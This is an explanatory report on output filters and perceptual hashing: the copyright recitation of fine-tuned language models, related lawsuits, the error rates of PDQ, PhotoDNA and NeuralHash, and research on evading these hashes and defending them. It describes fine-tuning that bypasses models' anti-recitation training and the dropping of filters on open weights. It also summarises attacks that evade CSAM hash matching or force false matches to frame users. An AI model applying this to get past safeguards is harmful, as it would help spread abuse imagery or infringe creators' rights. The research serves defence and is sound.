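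Several providers sell fine-tuning, which is extra training on a customer's own examples. Liu and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 books. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones.

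The 85–90% figure comes from a much looser measure than the one in the Harry Potter tests. It counts every word of a book that falls within a matching run of at least five words, pooled over many attempts. When the models had been fine-tuned on a different author's books, about three quarters of the words counted were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But runs of 50 or more words still covered a large part of some books, including 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* with GPT-4o.

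Fine-tuning can undo a model's training against reciting text, but it should not affect a separate output filter, and Google's filter did lower some of Gemini's scores. Liu and colleagues saw recitation stops for *Sapiens*, among other books, yet runs of at least 50 words from Gemini still covered 41.6% of it. The filter evidently caught the book on some attempts and let long passages through on others. DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who runs that model on their own computers can leave out the filter.

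### Paraphrase, characters and style

A model can borrow from a book without producing text that an index would match. In the tests of production models, GPT-4.1 produced no copying of *A Game of Thrones* that could be counted, but samples of its output retold a scene from the novel using its characters. The researchers saw all four models borrow plots, themes and names in this way, but did not measure it.

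Learned models can help here. Embeddings can match a paraphrase to its source even when the two share few phrases. A language model can compare two stories and list the plot points they share, and an image classifier can learn to recognise a famous cartoon character in a new pose.

All of these methods still need the original for comparison. In American law, independently writing the same thing as another author does not infringe that author's copyright, so a classifier that receives only the output cannot establish copying, even if the text reads like a professional song lyric.

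A large model might recognise a famous text because it has memorised it. Its parameters then serve as a list of known texts, but nobody can inspect or correct that list, and it is likely to be patchy. Liu and colleagues found that models could reproduce more of a book if it had more ratings on Goodreads, a book review site (rank correlation 0.70). A model that relied on memory to detect copying would presumably be weakest on obscure authors.

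HarmBench, a 2024 set of tests by Mazeika and colleagues, measures how often attacks get models to comply with harmful requests, and it scores copyright separately from other harms. For most harms, a fine-tuned language model classifies whether the output does what the request asked. For requests to reproduce songs and books, a program compares the output with the actual text using MinHash. This method splits each text into short overlapping pieces, applies many hash functions to them and keeps the lowest value from each function. The share of these values that match between two texts estimates what proportion of their pieces they have in common. If a model invents a plausible verse and presents it as real, the hash comparison will correctly find no copying, while a language model judging without the lyrics might well mistake it for the original.

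Having the original still doesn't settle how much similarity is too much. Anyone may use facts, stock scenes and common phrases. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge suggested at a hearing in autumn 2026 that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. An engineer setting a similarity threshold for such lyrics would have the same difficulty.

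### Filters in court

American courts have considered filters when deciding whether training a model is fair use, which is copying that the law allows without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between Claude and its users to filter inputs and outputs. The authors who sued did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Alsup held that the training was fair use, but said the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. He let the claims over pirated books go ahead.

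Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that their results undermine a premise of this ruling and of a similar one in favour of Meta. Their argument has merit, but nobody had tested Anthropic's filter in *Bartz*, so Alsup did not have to decide how good a filter must be. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report suggests that the amount copied in training may count less against a developer who effectively limits what the model can output. Liu and colleagues add that safeguards that are adequate today may become inadequate as people find new ways around them.

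In the publishers' lawsuit *Concord v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement in January 2025. Anthropic must investigate if the publishers report that the guardrails are failing. The agreement sets no error rate and does not settle whether anyone infringed. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court to rule in its favour in April 2026, arguing that users, not the company, cause Claude to output lyrics. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that a judge dismissed claims covering more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend and refile them.

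In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, in a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for those outputs. It also held that the memorised lyrics inside the model were infringing copies. OpenAI appealed.

The same court ruled against Suno in July 2026, and *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that the company has to pay damages. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) describes how the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in an imperfect, compressed form. On that view, even a perfect output filter would prevent only some of the infringements, because the copy inside the model would remain. London's High Court, however, found in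 November 2025 that Stability AI's image generator did not store the pictures it was trained on.

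## Perceptual hashes: how they are computed and how often they err

Many image filters use perceptual hashes because exact lookup misses photographs that an app has shrunk or compressed. Most perceptual hash functions first normalise the image, usually by shrinking it to a small fixed size and often by removing the colour. They then extract features, such as the brightness of each region, and reduce them to a code of fixed length. The filter compares this code with those on a list. Ofcom groups the functions by how they extract features. Microsoft's PhotoDNA divides the picture into squares, Meta's PDQ breaks it down into waves, and Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network.

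### A small example

Ofcom illustrates the process with a simple function. It converts a photograph to greyscale, divides it into a five-by-five grid of squares, and labels each square 1 if it is brighter than the average square or 0 if it is darker. Reading the labels row by row gives a 25-bit code. The first code below is Ofcom's, and the other two are invented.

| Picture | Code | Bits that differ from the original |
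|---|---|---|
| Original | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 01000 01010 01**1**10 01111 1101**0** | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 10010 00111 11010 11001 01101 | 13 |

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ. With a threshold of 3, the copy matches the original but the unrelated picture does not. If the bits in the codes of unrelated pictures were like coin tosses, two such codes would differ in about half their bits, here 12 or 13.

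A 25-bit code is much too short for real use. There are about 33.6 million possible codes, and 2,626 of them lie within three bits of any given one. An unrelated upload would therefore have about a 1 in 12,800 chance of matching a given entry, and would match about 78 entries on a list of a million.

### PDQ

Facebook, now Meta, published the code for PDQ in August 2019. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), PDQ draws heavily on an older function called pHash, although Facebook's engineers wrote the software from scratch.

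PDQ first shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of light and dark wave patterns, some broad and some fine. PDQ keeps a 16 × 16 grid of numbers for the broad patterns and turns each number into a 1 if it is above the grid's median and a 0 if not. These 256 bits are the hash. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, so it barely changes the hash. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, which is low if the picture is so uniform that its hash means little.

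PDQ's developers recommend treating a Hamming distance of 30 or less as a confident match. Two unrelated hashes should differ in about 128 bits. If their bits were independent coin tosses, the chance of them differing in 30 or fewer would be around 10⁻³⁸.

The bits in real pictures' hashes don't behave like random bits, but some functions come closer than others. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The distances between PDQ hashes clustered tightly around half the bits. A function based on colours did far worse, producing three groups of more than 20,000 photographs with identical hashes. Fifty million random comparisons can reveal a function that poor, but they are too few to measure how often a good one makes a false match.

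Near matches also take longer to find than exact ones, because the program can't go straight to one entry in an index. A common remedy is to cut each code into pieces, for example 16 pieces of 16 bits. If two PDQ codes differ in at most 30 bits, at least one piece must differ in no more than one bit, since two differences in every piece would make 32. The program can look up the pieces and their one-bit variants, and compute the full distance only for the entries it finds. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, used an index of this general kind and cut search times by about a third, with larger reductions on longer lists.

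### PhotoDNA

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and it is now the main function NCMEC uses to detect CSAM. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, so outside researchers have worked from leaked code. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives the first full mathematical description, of a function whose output was identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images.

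Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, describes the steps as far as they were known at the time. PhotoDNA converts the picture to grey, shrinks it to 26 × 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it adds up the rises and falls in brightness separately, both horizontally and vertically, which gives four numbers. The resulting hash is a row of 144 numbers from 0 to 255, or 1,152 bits at eight bits per number.

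Researchers usually compare two PhotoDNA codes *x* and *y* by their Euclidean distance:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²)

If every number in one code differs by 12 from its counterpart in the other, the distance is √(144 × 12²), or 144. Microsoft has not disclosed its distance measure or threshold. Steinebach suggests a threshold between 150 and 175, but adds that services with longer lists and more uploads may need a lower one.

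### NeuralHash

Apple announced in 2021 that it would check photos on people's devices as they uploaded them to iCloud. It withdrew the plan after strong criticism, but NeuralHash, the function it had developed for these checks, remains on its devices.

NeuralHash passes a resized picture through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021), engineers train the network to distinguish pairs in which one picture is an altered copy of the other from pairs in which the two look different. The article describes the original pictures as CSAM, but Apple says it did not train NeuralHash on any CSAM.

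The last step turns the numbers into 96 bits. The numbers serve as the coordinates of a point in a space cut by 96 fixed planes, and each bit records which side of one plane the point is on. Similar pictures give nearby points, which are usually on the same side of all 96 planes.

According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a picture that has been slightly cropped, resized or stripped of colour gets the same code as its original. The technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that Apple's system depended on this because it needed codes to match exactly. The network that computes the codes has more than 200 layers, and small rounding differences between devices can add up across them, so the same photograph might get slightly different codes on two devices. Apple would then have had to list both codes.

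| | PDQ | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Broad patterns of light and dark | Changes in brightness within 36 squares | Output of a neural network |
| Code | 256 bits | 144 numbers (1,152 bits) | 96 bits |
| Distance | Hamming | Euclidean, in most published tests | None, as codes must be identical |
| Threshold | 30 | 150 to 175, from outside tests | 0 |

### How often altered copies get through

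Dalins and colleagues could test PDQ on real CSAM because two of them worked for the Australian Federal Police. They took 225,887 images from ten investigations, altered each one in several ways and checked whether the altered copies still matched the originals at a threshold of 30. After conversion to another file format, 99.96% of the images still matched and almost 95% kept exactly the same hash. Nearly all copies shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side also matched, but many shrunk to 64 pixels did not. Adding a short text usually didn't prevent a match. Adding a large opaque logo, which the researchers regard as an extreme case, caused just over half the images to be missed.

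Cropping and rotation caused many more misses, and PDQ's designers don't claim it can handle them. An operator can compute extra codes for rotated and mirrored versions of each picture. In these tests, though, the extra codes would have helped only with a threshold of nearly 60, which would slow the search and produce more false matches.

Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on compressed and resized copies of 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. It missed about 1.3% of the copies at a threshold of 150 and about 0.5% at a threshold of 175. Cropping was again the weak point, and the miss rate rose from almost zero to 100% as he removed more of the picture. Microsoft announced an update in June 2023 to deal with mirrored and rotated copies.

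These tests measured how the functions cope with routine changes. People who set out to defeat a perceptual hash can do considerably better.

### The 2026 collision study

False matches are harder to measure, because they are rare and a small test will find none. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran a much larger test for their 2026 USENIX Security paper, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They took 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA research collection and as many pictures without people from another collection. They computed a code for each picture, looked for matches within each set and checked by eye whether the matching pictures looked alike. They studied only accidental collisions, between pictures that nobody had altered to make them match.

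If NeuralHash's 96 bits were independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the first false match should come after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) pictures. The exponent is half the code length because the program compares each new code with all the earlier ones, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures. Among the faces, the first false match came after about 2¹⁶ (70,000) pictures. The researchers also blurred the faces, since people who share CSAM sometimes blur faces to hide an abuser's identity.

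| Pictures (202,599 of each) | NeuralHash bits far from an even split, of 96 | Pictures with a false match | First false match after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Faces | 30 | 24 | 70,000 |
| Faces, light blur | 39 | 25 | 38,000 |
| Faces, medium blur | 51 | 260 | 6,200 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 61 | 588 | 3,100 |

PhotoDNA also produced no false matches on the pictures without people, so the false matches come from faces, or at least from pictures that are all of one kind. Here, a bit is "far from an even split" if it is 1 in fewer than 35% or more than 65% of the pictures. Uneven bits make codes agree more often. If bit *i* is 1 with probability *pᵢ*, two pictures agree on it with probability *pᵢ*² + (1 − *pᵢ*)². That is 50% for a bit that is 1 in half the pictures, and 68% for a bit that is 1 in 80% of them. Multiplying these probabilities for all 96 bits gives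 the chance that two codes are identical, if the bits are independent.

For unblurred faces, this calculation still predicts the first collision after about 2⁴³·⁵ pictures, so uneven bits explain only a small part of the shortfall. Most of it must come from bits that vary together. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested every pair of bits, which should agree about half the time if they are independent. For faces, 14% of the pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people. This is presumably because portraits share a layout, with a face in the middle and hair around it, so one bit helps predict many others.

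*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) introduces DinoHash, a newer perceptual hash that recognised altered copies more reliably than NeuralHash in a test on a million images. DinoHash's rate of false matches is too small to measure, so the paper calculates it with an equation. Error rates calculated this way may be unreliable, because such equations usually assume that the bits of a hash are independent, and for NeuralHash that assumption would have been badly wrong on faces.

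PhotoDNA's codes are twelve times as long as NeuralHash's, but they also produced false matches on unblurred faces. A threshold of 150 produced one falsely matched pair, at a distance of 144. A threshold of 175 produced 32 such pairs, the first after about 25,000 pictures.

Steinebach found no false matches below a distance of 200, which is consistent with Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's result because he made far fewer comparisons. His larger test compared 600 pictures with about 160,000 others, or about 96 million pairs, while they compared about 20 billion. At a threshold of 175, they found about one false match per 625 million pairs. At that rate, Steinebach would probably have found none even if all his pictures had been portraits.

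The study also reports high miss rates for the pictures in CelebA that duplicate or closely resemble others, of which there are at least 4,629. NeuralHash failed to match about two thirds of them, while PhotoDNA missed 24.1% at a threshold of 150 and 17.8% at 175. These rates are far above Steinebach's, at least partly because the study counted a broader set of similar pictures, including separate photographs of someone in almost the same pose as well as copies with a different colour filter. A function meant to recognise copies may reasonably give two separate photographs different codes, so the 24.1% is not an estimate of how much known CSAM PhotoDNA would miss.

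### Effective length

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sum up their false matches as an effective length. This is the number of fair, independent bits that an ideal hash would need to produce as many collisions as the real one did. If *N* distinct pictures include *q* that collide with at least one other, the effective length *n*′ is very nearly

n′ ≈ log₂(N² / q)

With the duplicates removed, *N* is 197,970. At a PhotoDNA threshold of 150, two pictures collided, so *N*²/*q* is about 19.6 billion and *n*′ is 34.2 bits. At 175, 64 pictures collided and *n*′ is 29.2 bits. On portraits, PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit hash therefore separates pictures about as well as an ideal hash of 34 or 29 bits, depending on the threshold. For NeuralHash, *n*′ is 30.7 bits on unblurred faces.

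The first figure is uncertain because it depends on a single pair. With three pairs it would have been 32.6 bits, and with none it could not have been calculated. The 29.2-bit figure is more reliable because it is based on 32 pairs.

Effective length also depends on the kind of picture measured. This figure describes how much the function's codes vary across portraits, and a more varied collection would give a higher one. Steinebach's tests hint at another reason the figure is so far below 1,152. Across 160,000 varied photographs, the numbers in PhotoDNA's codes averaged 64 out of 255, half of what an even spread would give, so the codes occupy only part of the available range.

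### Errors per comparison and per upload

The best-known figure for PhotoDNA's accuracy is a false positive rate of 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace it to Farid's 2019 statement to a US congressional committee, in which he did not explain how the figure was obtained. The European Commission repeated it in 2023 as an estimate "based on testing". The face study may refute the figure, depending on what the 50 billion refers to.

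If each comparison is between two pictures, the faces allow 202,599 × 202,598 / 2 comparisons, or about 20 billion. At the claimed rate of one error in 50 billion, the expected number of false matches is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is about one in three. The single pair at a threshold of 150 is therefore compatible with the claim, but the 32 pairs at 175 amount to about 80 times the claimed rate, which is too many to be compatible with it.

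But a service compares each upload with every entry on its list, and any of these comparisons can produce a false match. If the chance of a false match is *p* per comparison and the list has *L* entries, the chance per upload is about *L* × *p*, as long as that product is small. The table shows the difference between the two rates for a list of 5 million entries.

| | Per comparison | Per upload, with 5 million entries |
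|---|---|---|
| Claim, read per comparison | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Claim, read per upload | 1 in 250 million billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| PhotoDNA on faces, threshold 150 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 4,000 |
| PhotoDNA on faces, threshold 175 | 1 in 625 million | 1 in 125 |

If the claim is about errors per upload, it is wrong for portraits by a factor of more than 10 million, even at the stricter threshold. This is also the more natural reading, because the number comes from requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, under which the technology should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. A service classifies each image once, after checking it against the whole list, so a rate per image is a rate per upload.

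Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report their results as the share of pictures in a set that collide with any other picture in the same set. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, they estimate this share at 0.005% in a set of a million faces and 0.51% in a set of 100 million. At a threshold of 175, the estimates are 0.16% and 16.1%. The share is higher in the larger set because each picture has more others to collide with. A real service compares uploads with its list and not with each other, so its rate of false matches depends on the length of the list. The estimates for a set of a million therefore apply to a list of a million portraits, even if the service receives 100 million uploads.

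Even these rates assume that every upload and every entry is a portrait. Apple's (2021) review of its own system suggests that ordinary photographs produce far fewer false matches. Apple compared 100 million of them with codes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. It did not say how many codes it used, but if there were a million, NeuralHash's error rate on unblurred faces would have predicted about 60,000 false matches.

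Apple's test is closer to real use than the other, but nobody outside the company has repeated it, and it may have used a different version of NeuralHash. In 2021 a developer extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone, and others began to produce collisions. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the one it meant to use for CSAM, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021).

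### Do the results carry over to CSAM?

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to CSAM and say that error rates on it may be somewhat lower. CelebA consists mostly of celebrities facing the camera, more than 70% of them white, and real abuse images vary much more. For NeuralHash, the study counted only identical codes as matches. They believe Apple also meant to accept near matches, which would have meant fewer misses and more false matches.

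They chose faces because abuse images and the photographs on people's phones both often contain them. Dalins and colleagues checked how often each PDQ bit was 1 in abuse images, lawful pornography and a general collection, and found the split between 1s and 0s most uneven for the abuse images. This is some indirect evidence that pictures of one kind tend to have similar codes. If so, a lawful picture that resembles abuse images in its composition is more likely to cause a false match than a landscape is.

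Apple tested its system on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults and found no false matches, but a sample of this size can't rule out a false-match rate as high as about six in a million.

Both companies received the results before publication. Apple reproduced all of them, acknowledged the problems and said it was looking into solutions. Microsoft began discussions with the researchers, who say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. Apple had already replaced NeuralHash on its Macs without explanation around the end of 2023, a year after cancelling its scanning plan. The new version produced as many false matches as the old one on unblurred faces, and more on blurred faces.

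### Thirty matches before anyone looks

A service can tolerate some false matches if it doesn't act on one match alone. In Apple's design, the company could not decrypt any information about a user's matches until the account had passed a threshold, initially 30 matching photographs. A second, independent perceptual hash would then check low-resolution versions of those photographs, and a human reviewer would look at them before Apple closed the account and reported it to NCMEC.

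Apple promised that it would wrongly flag a given account less than once in a trillion, per year. It reached this figure by assuming one false match per million photographs, about 33 times the rate it had measured, and a photo library larger than any that existed. If false matches are independent and an account can expect λ of them, the chance of at least 30 is

P(30 or more) = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32, …

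With a million photographs, λ is 1 and the chance is about 10⁻³³. The chance stays below one in a trillion up to about 5.7 million photographs. But it depends heavily on the error rate. If one photograph in 100,000 caused a false match, λ would be 10 for the same million photographs, and the chance would rise to about one in 4 million.

Independence is the weaker assumption. People take many pictures of the same person in the same room, and if one falsely matches an entry on the list, the next may well match too. False matches would then come in clusters, and 30 of them would be much more likely than the formula implies. The human reviewer would still have checked such a cluster before any report was made. The threshold also meant that an account with 29 known abuse images would never have come to Apple's attention.

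Steinebach cites a similar claim about PhotoDNA, that it has a false positive rate below 1 in a trillion while missing fewer than 2% of copies. He attributes the claim to a study by NCMEC, but suspects that the figures mix test results with mathematical assumptions, and finds both rates unrealistic for cropped pictures.

Companies that use perceptual hashes at scale publish few error rates. Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% for 2024, after appeals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider this in line with their estimates for PhotoDNA, but the two numbers probably measure different things. Meta's figure is presumably the share of flagged items that it restored after appeals, which would imply a precision of 99.88% but would not be a false positive rate. It would also leave out wrongly flagged items that nobody appealed.

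## Deliberate attacks on perceptual hashes, and defences

The false matches and misses described so far were accidental, but people who share abuse images have a reason to cause misses deliberately, and others may want to cause false matches. The tolerance that lets a perceptual hash survive compression also helps attackers, because they can search for small changes to an image that gradually move its hash in a chosen direction.

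### What an attacker might want

Evasion stops a known abuse image from matching its stored hash, so a service that relies on the lookup will miss it unless a classifier or a user report catches it.

A forced collision makes a harmless picture match a forbidden one. The attacker needs only the forbidden picture's hash, not the picture itself. Sending someone these altered pictures might get their account flagged for abuse imagery, and uploading thousands could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) note in *Squint Hard Enough* that providers often ban reported users even when the police decide the match was false.

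On a service that scans its own servers, a reviewer can open a wrongly flagged file and see that it is harmless. An end-to-end encrypted service normally can't read its users' messages, so this check would take away some of the user's privacy. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) also warns that a government could spread altered protest photographs and use the matches to find out who had saved them.

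Inversion recovers information about a picture from its hash. It matters most to victims who submit hashes of intimate pictures on the understanding that nobody can turn the hashes back into images.

How well these attacks and defences work depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows exactly how the hash function works, while a black-box attacker can only submit pictures and observe the result, which may be the hash itself or just whether the upload went through. If scanning runs on users' devices, as Apple planned, anyone with a device can eventually extract the function and become a white-box attacker.

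### Attacks on NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. They changed the hashes of all 10,000 photographs they tried by making alterations that people could hardly see. Changing one bit is enough to evade a system that requires identical hashes. Tolerating small differences would not have stopped the attack, because they could also change at least half the bits every time, with only a slight further loss of image quality.

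Struppek and colleagues forced collisions for 90.8% of the photographs, using the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures as a stand-in for a list of abuse images. Some of the altered photographs had visible patches of colour. The researchers altered each photograph to match the hash on the list closest to its own, which is easier than matching a particular entry, though any entry would do for somebody trying to frame a user. The study did not test Apple's other safeguards, such as the minimum of 30 matches, which that person would still have had to get past.

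Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) showed in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* that an attacker can evade a perceptual hash function without knowing how it works, if they can obtain the hash of any picture as often as needed. They attacked 10,000 images for each of five functions, including PDQ, and failed on only one image, with one of the simpler functions. Most of the altered pictures looked very similar to the originals, although PDQ seemed to require the most visible changes.

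Prokos and colleagues forced collisions on PDQ and PhotoDNA, also without using the algorithms' inner workings. PDQ was somewhat more resistant. One of their published PDQ examples is 38 bits from its target, close to but still outside the recommended threshold of 30.

Researchers disagree about whether black-box attacks are a serious threat. *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024) found that hashes used in practice resist them under realistic limits on the number of queries and the damage to the picture. Much of the disagreement is probably about those limits, since Jain and colleagues didn't limit queries. Attacks can still work with limited access, though. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, tested theirs on live image search engines and had some success against Google and Yandex.

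### Loosening the threshold

An obvious response to evasion is to accept matches at a greater distance. Jain and colleagues tested this with PDQ at thresholds far looser than 30. They estimated how many false matches would result if a service the size of WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017, checked images against a list of 100,000.

| PDQ threshold | Evasion attempts that succeeded | Harmless images flagged per day |
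|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | about 1 million |
| 85 | 100% | about 130 million |
| 90 | 100% | about 1.6 billion |

At a threshold of 90, the service would flag more than a third of everything its users sent, and the attacks still moved each altered picture out of range of its original. Some of those pictures would match another entry by accident, because a long list with a loose threshold covers much of the space of possible hashes. With 500,000 entries on the list, 23.4% of the altered pictures would still match nothing.

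A looser threshold catches more copies with ordinary edits, as the PhotoDNA results on faces showed. But it also makes forced collisions easier, because the hash of the attacker's picture no longer has to be so close to the target hash.

A service could also add the hashes of altered copies to its list. Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures and found that the distance between the versions' hashes was typically about equal to the matching threshold. Listing one version would therefore often fail to catch another, and each added entry would make false matches more likely.

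### DualShield

A better defence has to make the match itself harder to disturb. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) presented DualShield, which can be added to an existing learned hash without retraining it. DualShield combines randomized smoothing, which changes how the service compares pictures, with hardening, which changes a picture before its owner publishes it.

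With smoothing, the service adds random noise to both the listed picture and the upload, compares their hashes, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It uses the majority result. To change that result, an alteration must push most of the comparisons over the threshold, rather than just one.

Hardening makes a small, carefully chosen change to the picture itself, so that copies match it by a wider margin. The owner publishes only the hardened version, so any attacker has to start from it.

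The tests covered eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash, and three image collections. The table gives averages over all eight hashes and three attack strengths.

| Defence | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% | – |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Against the full defence, white-box attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time at the lowest strength and 30.8% at the highest. At the highest strength, they beat the protected NeuralHash in 60% of attempts and another hash, SimDINO, in 98.3%. Attacks this strong visibly degrade the picture, which Sun and colleagues consider a drawback for the attacker. That may be true for a copyrighted photograph, but people who trade abuse images may well accept a degraded copy.

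One of the eight hashes, C-PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the configuration tested. A hash that matches everything is impossible to evade once smoothing returns "match", so C-PDQ's score of 0% is not evidence of robustness. Excluding C-PDQ, the white-box average would fall from 99.2% to 13.5%, still a large improvement.

C-PDNA also scored 0% with DualShield, but it matched about 6% of unrelated pairs. That rate applies to each comparison, so an unrelated upload checked against a list of 100 pictures would almost certainly match at least one. Most of the other hashes produced no false matches, though the test covered only 2,000 pairs.

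### What the certified radius guarantees

Smoothing also allows a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the noisy copies match with probability *p*. An attacker who alters the upload shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probability of a match can't fall far. For an alteration of size *δ*, it remains at least

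Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The majority still favours a match as long as this exceeds one half, which is true for every alteration smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

This is the certified radius. With DualShield's σ of 0.1, a match probability *p* of 84% gives a radius of 0.1, and 97.7% gives 0.2. The program estimates *p* from 5,000 noisy comparisons and uses a lower bound that is valid with 99.9% confidence for each pair.

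If all 5,000 comparisons match, that lower bound is 99.86% and the radius is 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes averaged this radius, so it mostly reflects the number of comparisons and the amount of noise, and doesn't mean the seven are equally robust. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum radius only to about 0.36.

The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the alteration, including by methods not yet invented, but the distance it covers, 0.3, is very small. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the picture's colour values. A test picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 of these values, each between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a total change of 0.3 alters each value by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Saving a photograph again as a JPEG typically changes it more than that.

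The tested attacks had sizes of 40, 90 and 180, about 130 to 600 times the certified radius. DualShield's low evasion rates against them are therefore experimental results that a better attack could overturn. The certificate also doesn't cover cropping or rotation, and it applies only to copies that matched before the attacker altered them. Sun and colleagues did not test forced collisions.

### Who can harden a picture

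Hardening cannot help with abuse images that are already in circulation, because offenders have the unhardened originals and altering the copy in a database does not change theirs. People who make new abuse images will not harden them either.

For these images, only the results for smoothing alone are relevant. Smoothing cut white-box evasion by more than half but barely reduced black-box evasion. Even at the lowest attack strength, white-box attacks succeeded against the smoothed NeuralHash in 43.7% of attempts.

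Smoothing would also be awkward to deploy for this purpose. It adds noise to the listed picture as well as the upload, so someone who holds the original has to compute the noisy hashes. Companies that screen for abuse images don't have the originals, so an organisation such as NCMEC would have to compute the hashes for every entry. Sun and colleagues describe the amount of computation required as an open problem.

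Hardening suits publishers who want to find altered copies of their own pictures, and it could suit an AI image generator that hardens each image before giving it to the user. But for some hashes, hardening required visible changes to the picture's texture. It also made several hashes worse at recognising ordinary edits. SSCD, for example, went from missing 0.5% of edited copies to missing 23.6%, mainly cropped and rotated ones.

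### Training a sturdier hash

Engineers can instead make the hash itself harder to fool. In *DINOHash* (2025), Singhi, Gupta and Struppek did this by training the DINOHash hash on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool it. When Sun and colleagues tested it without DualShield, white-box attacks still evaded it every time, but black-box attacks succeeded only 15.6% of the time.

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate the hashes of PhotoDNA or PDQ in a way that let them prove limits on evasion. During training, a program calculates how far the worst possible small alteration to an image could move its hash, then adjusts the network to reduce that distance.

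On photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, Yang and colleagues proved for every test image that no evasion was possible if each colour value changed by at most 8 steps out of 255. Training on adversarial examples alone allowed this proof for only 0.01% of the images. Yang and colleagues' guarantee is much more useful than DualShield's, which covers changes of less than a tenth of a step per value if the change is spread evenly. Larger changes can still evade detection. Without DualShield, white-box attackers evaded C-PDNA, which like C-PDQ is a version of CertPHash, in 94.2% of attempts.

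CertPHash also defends against forced collisions, but less successfully. Yang and colleagues certified images against them only for small pictures of handwritten digits, with about 95% certified, because the calculation was too demanding for larger networks. In practical tests, attackers still forced collisions on 18.7% of the photographs and 21.4% of the digits, compared with 89.8% and 100% for a network trained without protection.

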